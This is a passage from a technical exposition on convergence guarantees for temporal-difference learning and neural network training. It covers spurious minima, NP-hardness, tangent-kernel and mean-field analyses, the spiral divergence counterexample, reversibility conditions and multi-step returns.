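*Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) added a convergence rate for finitely many states. It measures the distance from the weights to the nearest solution instead of to a single $\theta^*$. With suitable step sizes proportional to $1/t$, the expected squared distance falls roughly like $(\ln t)/t$, on a single trajectory and without projection.

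### Where the guarantee stops

TD learning is well understood when the features are fixed, the data is on-policy and the policy is fixed, but DQN meets none of these conditions. Under all three, the value estimates converge to a unique limit with bounded error, and a known convergence rate holds without requiring independent features or a modified algorithm.

A fixed policy matters because $D$ and $P$ both depend on the policy. If the agent improves its policy as it learns, the matrix $A$ changes while the weights are still moving toward the old solution. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state that their analysis does not apply unless the policy eventually settles, and in some examples it never does. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover linear Q-learning, which takes a maximum over actions, though special cases such as optimal stopping behave like TD.

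The condition on features fails less obviously. The inequality $\mathbb E[v(s)^2]-\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s)v(s')]\ge(1-\gamma)\|v\|_\mu^2$ holds for *any* function $v$ on the states, including the error of a deep network, so on-policy updates would still reduce the error if the values could change freely. But training changes the values only through the weights. In a linear model, the same $\Phi$ converts a weight error into a value error and converts that value error into a weight update, which is why $\Phi$ appears on both sides of $A$. In a network, the gradient at the current weights does the second conversion, and it need not match the first. The two-weight network stuck at $w=-1$ is an extreme case, since its value error produced no weight update at all. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a smooth nonlinear model in which the updates do change the weight but drive it to infinity,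 even with on-policy data.

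## Training a neural network on fixed targets

While a target network holds the regression targets fixed, value learning is ordinary supervised training. If the targets never changed, would stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on random minibatches reach the global minimum of a network's squared loss?

Gradient descent may not reach the lowest possible loss, even for a single neuron. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) $\max(0,wx)$ trained on one data point, $x=1$ with target $y=1$, has loss $\tfrac12(\max(0,w)-1)^2$. If $w$ starts positive, the gradient is $w-1$, and descent brings $w$ to 1 and the loss to zero. If $w$ starts negative, the gradient is zero, and the loss stays at $\tfrac12$ however long training runs.

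If a network sums the outputs of $m$ such neurons and each starting weight has a random sign, training fails only if all $m$ weights start negative. The probability of this is $2^{-m}$, which is one half for a single neuron and about one in a thousand for ten. If at least one weight starts positive, small steps bring the sum of the positive weights to 1. A wider network is more likely to train successfully because it can fit the data without using all its neurons.

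### Local minima in small networks

Linear regression avoids this problem because its squared loss is convex, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum (Ye, 2026, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*). Convexity means that the loss at the average of two weight settings never exceeds the average of their losses. The loss of the two-weight network $c\cdot\max(0,wx)$ is not convex. The network fits the data point exactly, with zero loss, both at $c=w=1$ and at $c=4$, $w=\tfrac14$. Halfway between these settings, at $c=2.5$ and $w=0.625$, its output is about 1.56 and its loss is about 0.16.

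Having several perfect solutions would not be a problem, but spurious local minima could be. These are points where every small change in the weights raises the loss, although much better weights exist elsewhere. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for them in a setting that should have been easy. The inputs are Gaussian, and the targets come from a hidden "teacher" network, a sum of $k$ ReLUs with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The trained network has the same form, so it can reach zero loss. They minimised the expected loss directly, so there was no sampling noise.

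Spurious local minima provably exist for every $k$ from 6 to 20. The proof starts by running gradient descent numerically until it settles, then uses exact arithmetic to check that the gradient is tiny, that the loss curves upward in every direction and that the loss is well above zero. A Taylor expansion then guarantees a true local minimum very close to that point. In the minimum found for $k=6$, five neurons each nearly match one teacher neuron but lean a little toward the sixth, while the last neuron points partly away from it.

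Gradient descent also finds these minima often. The table gives the share of 1,000 random starts that ended in one.

| Neurons in the teacher | Same number in training | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

Realizability therefore does not guarantee that training succeeds, even with fixed targets and exact gradients. Adding a couple of extra neurons nearly eliminated the problem at these sizes, but the values in the middle column rise quickly with $k$, and the experiments stopped at 20 neurons.

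### Worst-case hardness

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can avoid bad minima on all data, where "fast" means that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for thousands of problems believed to have none. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimising squared error is NP-hard for one ReLU, even approximately, and for two ReLUs, even when an exact fit exists.

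Those proofs need inputs of high dimension. Froese and Hertrich (2023) showed in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that the problem is NP-hard even with two-dimensional inputs. They translate a logic puzzle into data points. Four ReLUs can form a straight ridge across the plane, and the points are placed so that only a few angles of the ridge fit them. Each angle stands for one choice in the puzzle, and the network fits all the data if and only if the choices solve the puzzle. Because it is hard even to tell whether zero error is possible, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error within any constant factor of the best. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that a version of the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is probably harder still.

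These results concern data built to be difficult, which value learning may never produce. They still show that a theorem that guarantees fast global convergence has to assume something about the data or the network. Froese and Hertrich note that the difficulty can be avoided with at least as many hidden neurons as data points, because an exact fit then always exists (as long as no input appears with two different targets). They therefore assume fewer neurons than data points.

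### Neurons that stay inactive

Width made failure unlikely in the one-neuron example, but it can also make training nearly certain to miss the exact minimum. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every possible input, the gradient is zero for both its incoming and its outgoing weights. Changing the step size doesn't help, nor does using an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients using their past values. With random starting weights, each neuron has some chance of being inactive in this way, so a wide layer almost surely contains several.

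Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) prove this for deep ReLU networks in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. They show that the lowest loss with at least three inactive neurons in the first hidden layer is strictly higher than the lowest loss without that restriction. The probability that SGD or Adam ever reaches the global minimum of the training loss therefore tends to zero as the number of weights grows.

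This may not matter much, because a layer of 1,000 neurons with 100 inactive ones is effectively a layer of 900, and its best loss may be almost as low. Do and colleagues stress that training may still succeed by approaching a loss slightly above the minimum. Their theorem also assumes that, with probability tending to 1, no weights fit the training data exactly. For networks with one hidden layer and distinct inputs, this requires more data points than neurons, so the amount of data has to grow with the network.

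The loss on the training data approximates the expected loss over the distribution that produced the data. In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) proved that training has a positive probability of never approaching the optimum of this expected loss. The result does not require the network to grow. It holds for any fully connected architecture with at least one hidden layer and any activation function that is flat on some interval but not everywhere. The only substantial assumption about the data is that the best prediction depends on the input.

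The proof uses the event that a whole layer is inactive, in which case the network permanently gives the same output for every input. This event may be very improbable, but it becomes likely in very deep networks, since one inactive layer is enough. If each layer of ten neurons independently had a $2^{-10}$ chance of being inactive, a network of 1,000 such layers would contain at least one inactive layer about 62% of the time.

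### How a step changes the predictions

To prove that training succeeds, it helps to follow the predictions instead of the weights. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output, and let the weights follow the negative gradient of $L=\tfrac12\sum_j(f(x_j;\theta)-y_j)^2$ in infinitely small steps. By the chain rule, the prediction at $x_i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x_i;\theta)=\sum_j K_{ij}\,\big(y_j-f(x_j;\theta)\big),$$
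$$K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta).$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry $K_{ij}$ measures how strongly an error at $x_j$ moves the prediction at $x_i$. (Many authors keep the name for the kernel at the starting weights.)

The earlier TD step on the two-weight network illustrates this. With $c=w=1$, the gradient is $(1,1)$ at $x=1$ and $(2,2)$ at $x=2$, so the kernel is 2 between $x=1$ and itself, and 4 between $x=1$ and $x=2$. The step size times the TD error was 0.18, so the kernel entries give predicted rises of 0.36 at $x=1$ and 0.72 at $x=2$. The actual rises were 0.39 and 0.78, and the small differences come from second-order terms. The estimate at $x=2$, which supplied the target, rose by more than the estimate the step was meant to correct because its kernel entry is larger.

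With fixed targets, the kernel also controls the speed of training. Write $u$ for the vector of predictions and $y$ for the targets. The squared length of the gradient is then

$$\|\nabla L\|^2=(u-y)^\top K\,(u-y)\ \ge\ \lambda\,\|u-y\|^2=2\lambda L,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. An inequality of this kind, in which a large loss forces a large gradient, is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$, so if $\lambda$ stays above a fixed positive number, then $L(t)\le e^{-2\lambda t}L(0)$. Optimisation theorists call such an exponential decrease linear convergence. The argument never uses convexity, and it rules out every stationary point except those with zero loss.

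The neuron stuck at a negative weight fails the condition because its kernel is zero while its loss is $\tfrac12$. A proof for a real network must therefore show that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive at the start and stays positive as the weights change.

### The lazy regime

Large width accomplishes both. Consider

$$f(x;w)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, each $a_r$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and the weights $w_r$ start as independent standard normal numbers. For a ReLU network and the single input $x=1$, the kernel equals the share of neurons with positive weight. With one neuron it is 0 or 1, and with thousands it is very close to one half.

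To raise the output by 1, the weights of the roughly $m/2$ active neurons each have to move by about $2/\sqrt m$, which is 0.02 for a network of 10,000 neurons. Only about 1.6% of the weights start within 0.02 of zero, so an even smaller share of neurons can switch on or off, and the kernel hardly changes.

A first-order expansion around the starting weights $w^0$ gives the general picture:

$$f(x;w)=f(x;w^0)+\nabla f(x;w^0)^\top(w-w^0)+\text{remainder}.$$

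Suppose $\sigma$ is smooth, with second derivative at most $C$. Each neuron's second-order term has a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, so at $x=1$ the remainder is at most $C\|w-w^0\|^2/(2\sqrt m)$. The shifts above give a squared distance of about $\tfrac m2\cdot\tfrac4m=2$, whatever the width, so the remainder is at most about $C/\sqrt m$, while the linear term changes the output by 1.

Training is called lazy when the linear term accounts for essentially all of the change in the network's output. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at the random starting weights, and its loss is effectively convex in the weights. Cai and colleagues use the same linearisation in their proof for TD learning.

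### Global convergence for very wide networks

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave a complete proof for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They fix the output signs and train the hidden weights on $n$ data points with inputs of length 1 and bounded targets. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, which is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. If the width is at least of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4p^3)$, then with probability at least $1-p$ over the starting weights, gradient flow satisfies

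$$\|u(t)-y\|^2\ \le\ e^{-\lambda_0t}\,\|u(0)-y\|^2.$$

The main difficulty in the proof is a circular dependency. The error falls quickly only if the kernel stays nearly constant, the kernel stays nearly constant only if the neurons barely move, and the neurons barely move only if the error falls quickly. The proof resolves this by contradiction. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue remains at least $\lambda_0/2$ as long as no neuron moves farther than about $p\lambda_0/n^2$. Suppose some neuron eventually exceeds this distance, and consider the first time this happens. Until then, the error falls exponentially, and summing the gradients shows that no neuron has moved farther than about $n/(\lambda_0\sqrt{mp})$. If $m$ is large enough to make this bound smaller than $p\lambda_0/n^2$, there is a contradiction. Solving for $m$ gives the width in the theorem.

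That width is enormous, since $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$ for 1,000 data points. Du and colleagues used simple probability bounds and expected that sharper ones would reduce the width. They also proved linear convergence for steps of finite size, but only with the full gradient. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) lowered the required width for one hidden layer. It also covered minibatch SGD by showing that SGD with a small enough step size stays close to the continuous path.

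*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves that SGD trains deep networks to a loss of $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The required width and the number of steps are polynomial in the number of data points, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. The paper shows that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss near the starting weights, which is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition again, and that SGD converges without leaving this neighbourhood. A concurrent paper, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), builds the kernel up layer by layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that it covers only smooth activations and full gradients, and that its running time for fully connected networks grows exponentially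 with depth.

SGD can converge linearly here, even though its noise usually slows it down, because these networks fit every data point exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero at the solution, so random sampling adds no noise there. Value learning loses this advantage whenever transitions are random, because two visits to the same state can lead to different next states and so to different targets, and no function fits both. Some noise then remains at the best fit even with frozen targets, like the $\sigma^2$ in the bounds for linear TD.

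More fundamentally, lazy training may not resemble what networks do in practice. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and that practical training often takes the weights beyond the region their theorem covers. They plotted the loss around the training path of a 19-layer image classifier and found that the gradient still led downhill throughout. This is encouraging evidence from image classification, but not a proof. Another drawback of lazy training is that the features never adapt to the data. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a follow-up result in which a three-layer network learns functions that no method with a fixed kernel can provably learn as well.

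### Global optimality when the neurons move

If the factor in front of the sum is $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, the neurons can no longer stay near their starting points, because to change the output by 1, each active neuron has to move by an amount that does not shrink as the network grows. This is the mean-field regime, in which one describes the network by the distribution of its neurons and tracks how that distribution changes.

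The squared loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, even though it is not convex in the weights. The output is an average over neurons, so it is linear in their distribution, and the squared loss is a convex function of the output. Averaging the weights of the two perfect solutions $c=w=1$ and $c=4$, $w=\tfrac14$ gave an output of 1.56. Averaging their distributions instead gives a network with half its neurons of each kind, and its output is exactly 1.

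Although the loss is convex over distributions of neurons, gradient descent can still get stuck at a suboptimal distribution because it can only move existing neurons, not create new ones elsewhere. A distribution is stationary when the gradient is zero at every neuron in it, but it is optimal only if adding a neuron anywhere would not lower the loss. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) gives two conditions that prevent gradient descent from getting stuck in this way. The starting distribution must be spread widely enough that some neurons always lie near any direction in which a new neuron would lower the loss, and the output must scale in a regular way with a neuron's weights, as it does for ReLUs. Near a stationary point that is not optimal, the neurons in such a direction then grow until they move the network away from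 it.

The theorem guarantees that if the gradient flow of an infinitely wide network converges, its limit is a global minimiser. It does not establish that the flow converges or how long that would take. It also assumes exact gradients and continuous time, and Du and colleagues describe its treatment of ReLU networks as only formal. In experiments, Chizat and Bach saw the predicted behaviour with a modest number of neurons. They also note concurrent work that obtained a quantitative guarantee by adding noise to SGD. Settai and colleagues study TD learning in this kind of setting.

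### A result for deep linear networks

A theorem from October 2026 covers SGD on deep linear networks of ordinary width, without keeping the weights near their starting values. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices, $W_N\cdots W_1x$, with no activation function between them. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the separate matrices. For example, with two layers of one weight each and the data point $x=y=1$, the loss is $\tfrac12(w_2w_1-1)^2$. At $w_1=w_2=0$ both derivatives are zero, but the loss is $\tfrac12$, above its minimum of 0.

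Standard theorems about SGD assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate, or that the weights stay bounded. The first assumption is false for these networks because the gradient can grow like the weights raised to the power $2N-1$, so a single unlucky step could make the next one even larger. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, prevent this by adding the penalty $\lambda\big(\tfrac12\|W\|^2\big)^\beta$ to the squared loss, with $\beta\ge N$. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of all squared weights. Once the weights are large enough, the penalty pulls them inward more strongly than any minibatch can push them outward. (If $\beta=N$, the two effects grow equally fast, so $\lambda$ must also be large enough.) The weights therefore stay bounded in every run, provided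 the step sizes are suitably limited.

Because the weights are bounded, the stochastic-approximation argument used for linear TD applies here too. Under the same conditions on the sum of the step sizes and the sum of their squares, SGD follows the gradient flow more and more closely. The flow lowers the penalised loss except at critical points, where the gradient is zero. Nguegnang and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the loss converges, and both its gradient and the distance from the weights to the set of critical points go to zero.

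This is weaker than global convergence to the lowest loss. In the two-weight example, the origin is still a critical point after adding the penalty, and the theorem allows SGD to start there and stay there. For the loss without a penalty, earlier work had shown that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, under conditions on the layer sizes. With SGD's random steps, even whether the weights stay bounded in that case is an open problem, according to Nguegnang and colleagues.

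## Why moving targets can make a nonlinear model diverge

With frozen targets, small gradient steps lower a loss, at least on average. When the targets move with the weights, there is generally no such loss, so convergence depends on some other condition. On-policy data are enough for a linear model, but a nonlinear model can diverge even with on-policy data, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 example, where every reward is zero.

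Textbooks usually attribute divergence to the "deadly triad" of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. This example diverges without off-policy data, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says in a footnote that two of the three may be enough.

### The expected update as a flow

If the steps are very small, the sampling noise averages out and the weights follow the expected update along a smooth path. Brandfonbrener and Bruna analyse this idealised version. For an environment with $n$ states, let $V(\theta)$ be the list of all $n$ estimates, let $J(\theta)$ be the matrix whose rows are their gradients, and let $A$ now stand for $D(I-\gamma P)$, the matrix that belongs to a lookup table. The weights then move according to

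$$\dot\theta=-J(\theta)^\top A\,\big(V(\theta)-V^\pi\big).$$

The last factor is the value error. Multiplying it by $-A$ gives the push that each state's value would receive in a lookup table, and $J^\top$ converts those pushes into a change in the weights. In a linear model $J$ is always $\Phi$, and the equation becomes

$$\dot\theta=-\Phi^\top A\Phi\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

| | Linear model | General model |
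|---|---|---|
| Value error | $\Phi(\theta-\theta^*)$, plus a constant that exerts no push on the weights | $V(\theta)-V^\pi$, with no fixed relation to the weight error |
| Push on the values | $-A$ times the value error | The same |
| Conversion into a weight change | $\Phi^\top$, constant | $J(\theta)^\top$, which changes with the weights |
| Quantity certain to fall | $\Vert\theta-\theta^*\Vert^2$ | None in general |

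Multiplying the general equation by $J$ shows how the values themselves move:

$$\dot V=-K(\theta)\,A\,(V-V^\pi),\qquad K=JJ^\top,$$

where $K$ is the tangent kernel. Suppose that $K$ were constant and invertible, and write $v$ for the value error. The quantity $v^\top K^{-1}v$ would then fall at the rate $2v^\top Av$, which is positive for on-policy data, and TD would converge to the true values. A curved model can therefore diverge only because its kernel changes along the way. The quantity that shrinks at one moment is no longer the one that shrinks at the next.

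### Why no loss has to fall

Let $g(\theta)$ be the right-hand side of the general equation. If $g$ were the downhill direction of some loss $L$, its matrix of derivatives would be minus the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, and so symmetric. Differentiating $g$ gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}=-J^\top AJ-\sum_s\big[A(V-V^\pi)\big]_s\,\nabla^2V(s;\theta).$$

The sum on the right consists of second-derivative matrices, which are always symmetric, so any asymmetry comes from $J^\top AJ$. This matrix is symmetric for every $J$ only if $A$ is symmetric. $A$ is symmetric only if the agent travels from $s$ to $s'$ exactly as often as it travels back, which is the condition derived earlier for the lookup table.

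The chain that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used for their counterexample shows what the asymmetry does. It has three states and the transition matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\[2pt] 0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

At each step the agent stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it moves from state 1 to 3, from 3 to 2, or from 2 to 1, so it only circulates in one direction. It spends a third of its time in each state. All rewards are zero, so all true values are zero.

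The sets of three estimates that sum to zero form a plane. With $\gamma=0.9$, applying $\gamma P$ to estimates in this plane shrinks them to 45% of their length and rotates them by 60°. For a lookup table, the expected update therefore has a component in the direction of this rotation at every point on a circle around zero. If the update always pointed in the direction of steepest descent on some loss, that loss would keep decreasing as the estimates moved once around the circle in the direction of rotation. This is impossible because the loss must return to its starting value when the estimates do.

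This alone does not cause divergence. The lookup table converges on this chain because the update also moves the values toward the solution from every point, and linear TD converges with the same asymmetric $A$. But gradient descent lowers its loss at every small step, whereas proving that TD converges requires finding a quantity that decreases in this way.

### The spiral counterexample

The diverging model has a single weight $\theta$, so the value functions it can represent form a curve:

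$$V(\theta)=e^{\varepsilon\theta}\Big(a\cos\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\theta+b\,\sin\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\theta\Big).$$

*Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (Agazzi and Lu, 2019) uses $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $a=(10,-7,-3)$. The vector $b$, about $(2.31,\,7.51,\,-9.81)$, is $a$ rotated by 90° within the plane. As $\theta$ increases, the estimates trace a tightly wound spiral around zero in the same direction that $\gamma P$ rotates them, growing by about 7.5% with each full turn.

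The table works out one expected update at $\theta=0$.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10 | −7 | −3 |
| Average target | 3.15 | 1.35 | −4.5 |
| Average TD error | −6.85 | 8.35 | −1.5 |
| Derivative of the estimate with respect to $\theta$ | 2.10 | 6.43 | −8.53 |
| Push on $\theta$ (error times derivative) | −14.4 | 53.7 | 12.8 |

The agent visits the states equally often, so the average push is $+17.4$ and $\theta$ rises. All three targets are closer to zero than the largest estimate, and a lookup table would move its values both inward, toward zero, and sideways. A model with one weight can only move its values along the spiral, which runs almost at right angles to the inward direction. It therefore follows only the sideways part, which takes its values outward along the spiral.

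The same thing happens everywhere on the spiral, because all its points are alike apart from rotation and scale. The weight rises at a rate of about $0.11\,\|V\|^2$, where $\|V\|^2$ is the sum of the squared estimates. Growth therefore speeds up as the estimates grow, and in continuous time the estimates become infinite at about $t=2.9$, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Better weights always lie in the other direction. Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues point out in *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation* (2009) that the model approaches the true values as $\theta$ goes to minus infinity.

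The update in this example is the gradient of a loss, because with one weight the derivative matrix is a single number and therefore symmetric. The loss is about $-5.5\,\|V\|^2$, and TD lowers it without bound by making the estimates larger. A falling loss therefore does not rule out divergence unless a lower loss also means a smaller error.

The model still diverges if the algorithm freezes each target until gradient descent has fully converged on it. Each round rotates the estimates by about 59° and makes them about 1.2% larger, so they grow without limit.

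Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could diverge in this way. Brandfonbrener and Bruna showed that the environment, at least, need not be unusual, because some smooth model diverges from every starting point whenever $A$ has a non-real eigenvalue. Their construction embeds a spiral in a larger model, whose other weights can move the values freely in all but one of the remaining directions. These models are also contrived, but a convergence theorem that covers such environments must include an assumption that excludes these models.

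### Reversible environments

One way to exclude them is to make $A$ symmetric. A chain with this property is reversible, meaning that a recording of a long run would have the same statistics if played backwards. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that expected TD is then gradient descent for any smooth model, on half of the loss

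$$v^\top Av=(1-\gamma)\,\|v\|_\mu^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[(v(s')-v(s))^2\big],\qquad v=V(\theta)-V^\pi.$$

The same expression appeared in the proof for linear models, with the value error in place of $v$. In Ollivier's proof, the gradient of half this loss is $\tfrac12J^\top(A+A^\top)v$. When $A$ is symmetric, this equals $J^\top Av$, the negative of the TD update. In an irreversible chain, TD leaves out the gradient terms that pair the derivative at the next state with the error at the current one. Estimating those terms would require sampling transitions backwards, from a state to its possible predecessors.

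The spiral example shows the effect if the agent moves to each of the other two states with probability one quarter and stays with probability one half. Applying $\gamma P$ then shrinks the estimates to 22.5% of their length without turning them, so the update pulls them straight inward. Only a small component of this pull lies along the curve, but it now points inward, so the estimates shrink slowly to zero. Brandfonbrener and Bruna simulated cases in between by adding reverse moves to the original chain, and found that divergence turned into convergence when the reverse moves were likely enough.

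Gradient descent on a network can still stop at a local minimum. The hidden unit that starts with a negative weight and never activates is stuck whether or not the chain is reversible. The loss can also be low when the error is sizeable. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the loss consists almost entirely of differences between the errors at neighbouring states, so errors that vary slowly across the environment add little to it. Ollivier notes that for a random walk on a cycle of $n$ states, the difference term can be smaller than the variance of the error by a factor of about $n^2$.

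The main limitation is that few problems are reversible, and reversibility depends on both the policy and the environment. Ollivier's natural example of a reversible problem is navigation on a map where every path runs both ways and the agent directly picks its next location.

Later work extended the loss to non-reversible chains. In a linear model, the asymmetric part of $A$ contributes nothing to $x^\top Ax$, so a TD step has the same component toward the solution as a gradient step on Ollivier's loss. Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2023), in *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, show that this property holds approximately for wide networks, provided the algorithm keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their starting point.

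### Trading reversibility against an even response

The spiral diverges because of both the environment and the model. The environment rotates the value estimates, and the model blocks the inward pull that would otherwise make them converge. Brandfonbrener and Bruna measure both effects and prove that TD converges when their combination is mild enough.

For the environment, split $A$ into a symmetric part $S=\tfrac12(A+A^\top)$, which pulls the error inward, and an antisymmetric part $R=\tfrac12(A-A^\top)$, which turns it. The reversibility coefficient compares the two:

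$$\rho=\min_{v}\ \frac{\|Sv\|^2+\|Av\|^2}{\|Rv\|^2}.$$

In a reversible environment, $R$ is zero and $\rho$ is infinite. The corresponding measure for the model is the condition number of its tangent kernel, which is the kernel's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The condition number is 1 if the model responds equally to pushes in every direction, as a lookup table does, and infinite if the model cannot respond to pushes in some direction.

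The theorem requires the condition number to be below $\rho$ at every setting of the weights. The values then converge to the true value function from any starting weights. The proof tracks the quantity $v^\top Sv$, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,v^\top Sv=\|J^\top Rv\|^2-\|J^\top Av\|^2-\|J^\top Sv\|^2.$$

Only the turning term can increase the error. The condition number limits how much more strongly $J^\top$ can amplify one vector than another, so if the condition number is below $\rho$, the other two terms outweigh the turning term and the error shrinks.

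For the three-state chain, $\rho$ is about 8.9. The spiral model has a kernel of rank 1 on three states, so its condition number is infinite and the theorem does not apply. The theorem's condition is much stricter for longer one-way cycles. With 20 states in a ring, a one-half chance of moving on at each step and $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho$ is about 1.1, so a network would have to respond almost as evenly as a lookup table for the theorem to apply.

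The theorem also assumes finitely many states and the noiseless flow in continuous time. A finite condition number requires at least as many weights as states, which rules out most problems where anyone would want to use a network. Brandfonbrener and Bruna suggest that the size of a finite data set, such as a replay memory, might replace the number of states, but they do not prove this. The theorem is mostly useful as an explanation, since it identifies which features of the model and the environment can together cause divergence.

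### Networks whose output scales with their weights

A different condition, homogeneity, covers models that people do use. A model is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $k$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $k$, say $k^h$. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous at any depth. For example, doubling the weights $c$ and $w$ in the network $c\cdot\max(0,wx)$ quadruples its output.

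Homogeneity rules out the geometry of the spiral. By a theorem of Euler's, $J\theta=hV$, so by rescaling its weights the model can always shrink all its estimates in proportion. The spiral model almost entirely lacks this ability. Inserting Euler's identity into the flow gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta\|^2=-2h\,V^\top A\,(V-V^\pi).$$

The on-policy inequality implies that $V^\top AV$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\|V\|_\mu^2$. The other term, $V^\top AV^\pi$, equals $V^\top D\bar r$ by the Bellman equation, where $\bar r$ is the vector of expected rewards. This term is at most $\|V\|_\mu\|\bar r\|_\mu$, so the weights shrink whenever $\|V\|_\mu$ exceeds $\|\bar r\|_\mu/(1-\gamma)$.

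This is how Brandfonbrener and Bruna prove their bound on the size of the estimates. The lower limit of $\|V\|_\mu$ over time, meaning the level to which it keeps returning, is at most $\|\bar r\|_\mu/(1-\gamma)$, for any finite number of states and any number of weights. The proof does not cover the times in between, because large weights can produce small estimates when neurons cancel one another or are inactive, so a limit on the estimates at one moment does not limit the weights. If large weights always produced large estimates, the bound would hold at all late times, with a larger constant. Ordinary ReLU networks do not satisfy this extra condition. (Strictly speaking, the flow also needs a smooth model, and a ReLU has a kink at zero.)

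Brandfonbrener and Bruna also bound the error by adding a linear model to the network's output, $V=\Phi\theta_1+f(\theta_2)$ with $f$ homogeneous. The lower limit of the distance to the true values is then at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of the best linear fit. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 20, compared with 10 in the main theorem for purely linear TD, so the worst-case bound is not much worse than for a linear model alone. The bound does not improve when the network can represent functions that the linear part cannot.

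### Why multi-step returns help

A $k$-step return replaces the usual target with the next $k$ observed rewards plus the discounted estimate for the state reached after them. In the flow equation, $A$ becomes $D(I-(\gamma P)^k)$. The current estimates enter the target with weight $\gamma^k$, and $P^k$ averages them over more states as $k$ grows, which reduces the turning.

On the spiral, each application of $\gamma P$ turns the estimates by 60°, so three applications turn them by 180°, pointing straight back through zero. The sideways component then disappears, leaving only the inward pull, and $\theta$ falls. The model still diverges with $k=2$, but Brandfonbrener and Bruna simulated the flow and found that it converges at $k=3$.

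Their general result is that convergence to the true values holds if the tangent kernel's condition number $\kappa$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{\kappa}<\frac{\mu_{\min}}{\mu_{\max}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{(\gamma\lambda_2)^k}$$

at all weights. Here $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest shares of time spent in any state, and $\lambda_2<1$ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of $P$, which is smaller the faster the chain mixes. For the three-state chain, $k=5$ allows condition numbers up to about 490, and $k=10$ allows 3.7 million. Any model whose condition number stays below some finite bound therefore converges for a large enough $k$. The spiral's is infinite, so its convergence at $k=3$ goes beyond the theorem.

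However, the target becomes noisier because it now includes $k$ random rewards and transitions. The theorem also assumes that the policy being evaluated generated all $k$ steps, which is not true of old data in a replay memory.

### How often deep Q-learning diverges

These theorems concern TD for a fixed policy. Deep Q-learning adds off-policy data and a maximum over actions, and even linear models can diverge with off-policy data. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the counterexamples. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a two-state linear case and calls it "not a pathological construction". Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, considered most such examples contrived and set out to measure how often a working algorithm diverges.

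They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each, for about 20 million frames per run. They clipped rewards to lie between $-1$ and 1 and used $\gamma=0.99$, so no true value can exceed 100 in magnitude. Any estimate beyond that bound must be wrong, and they called this soft divergence.

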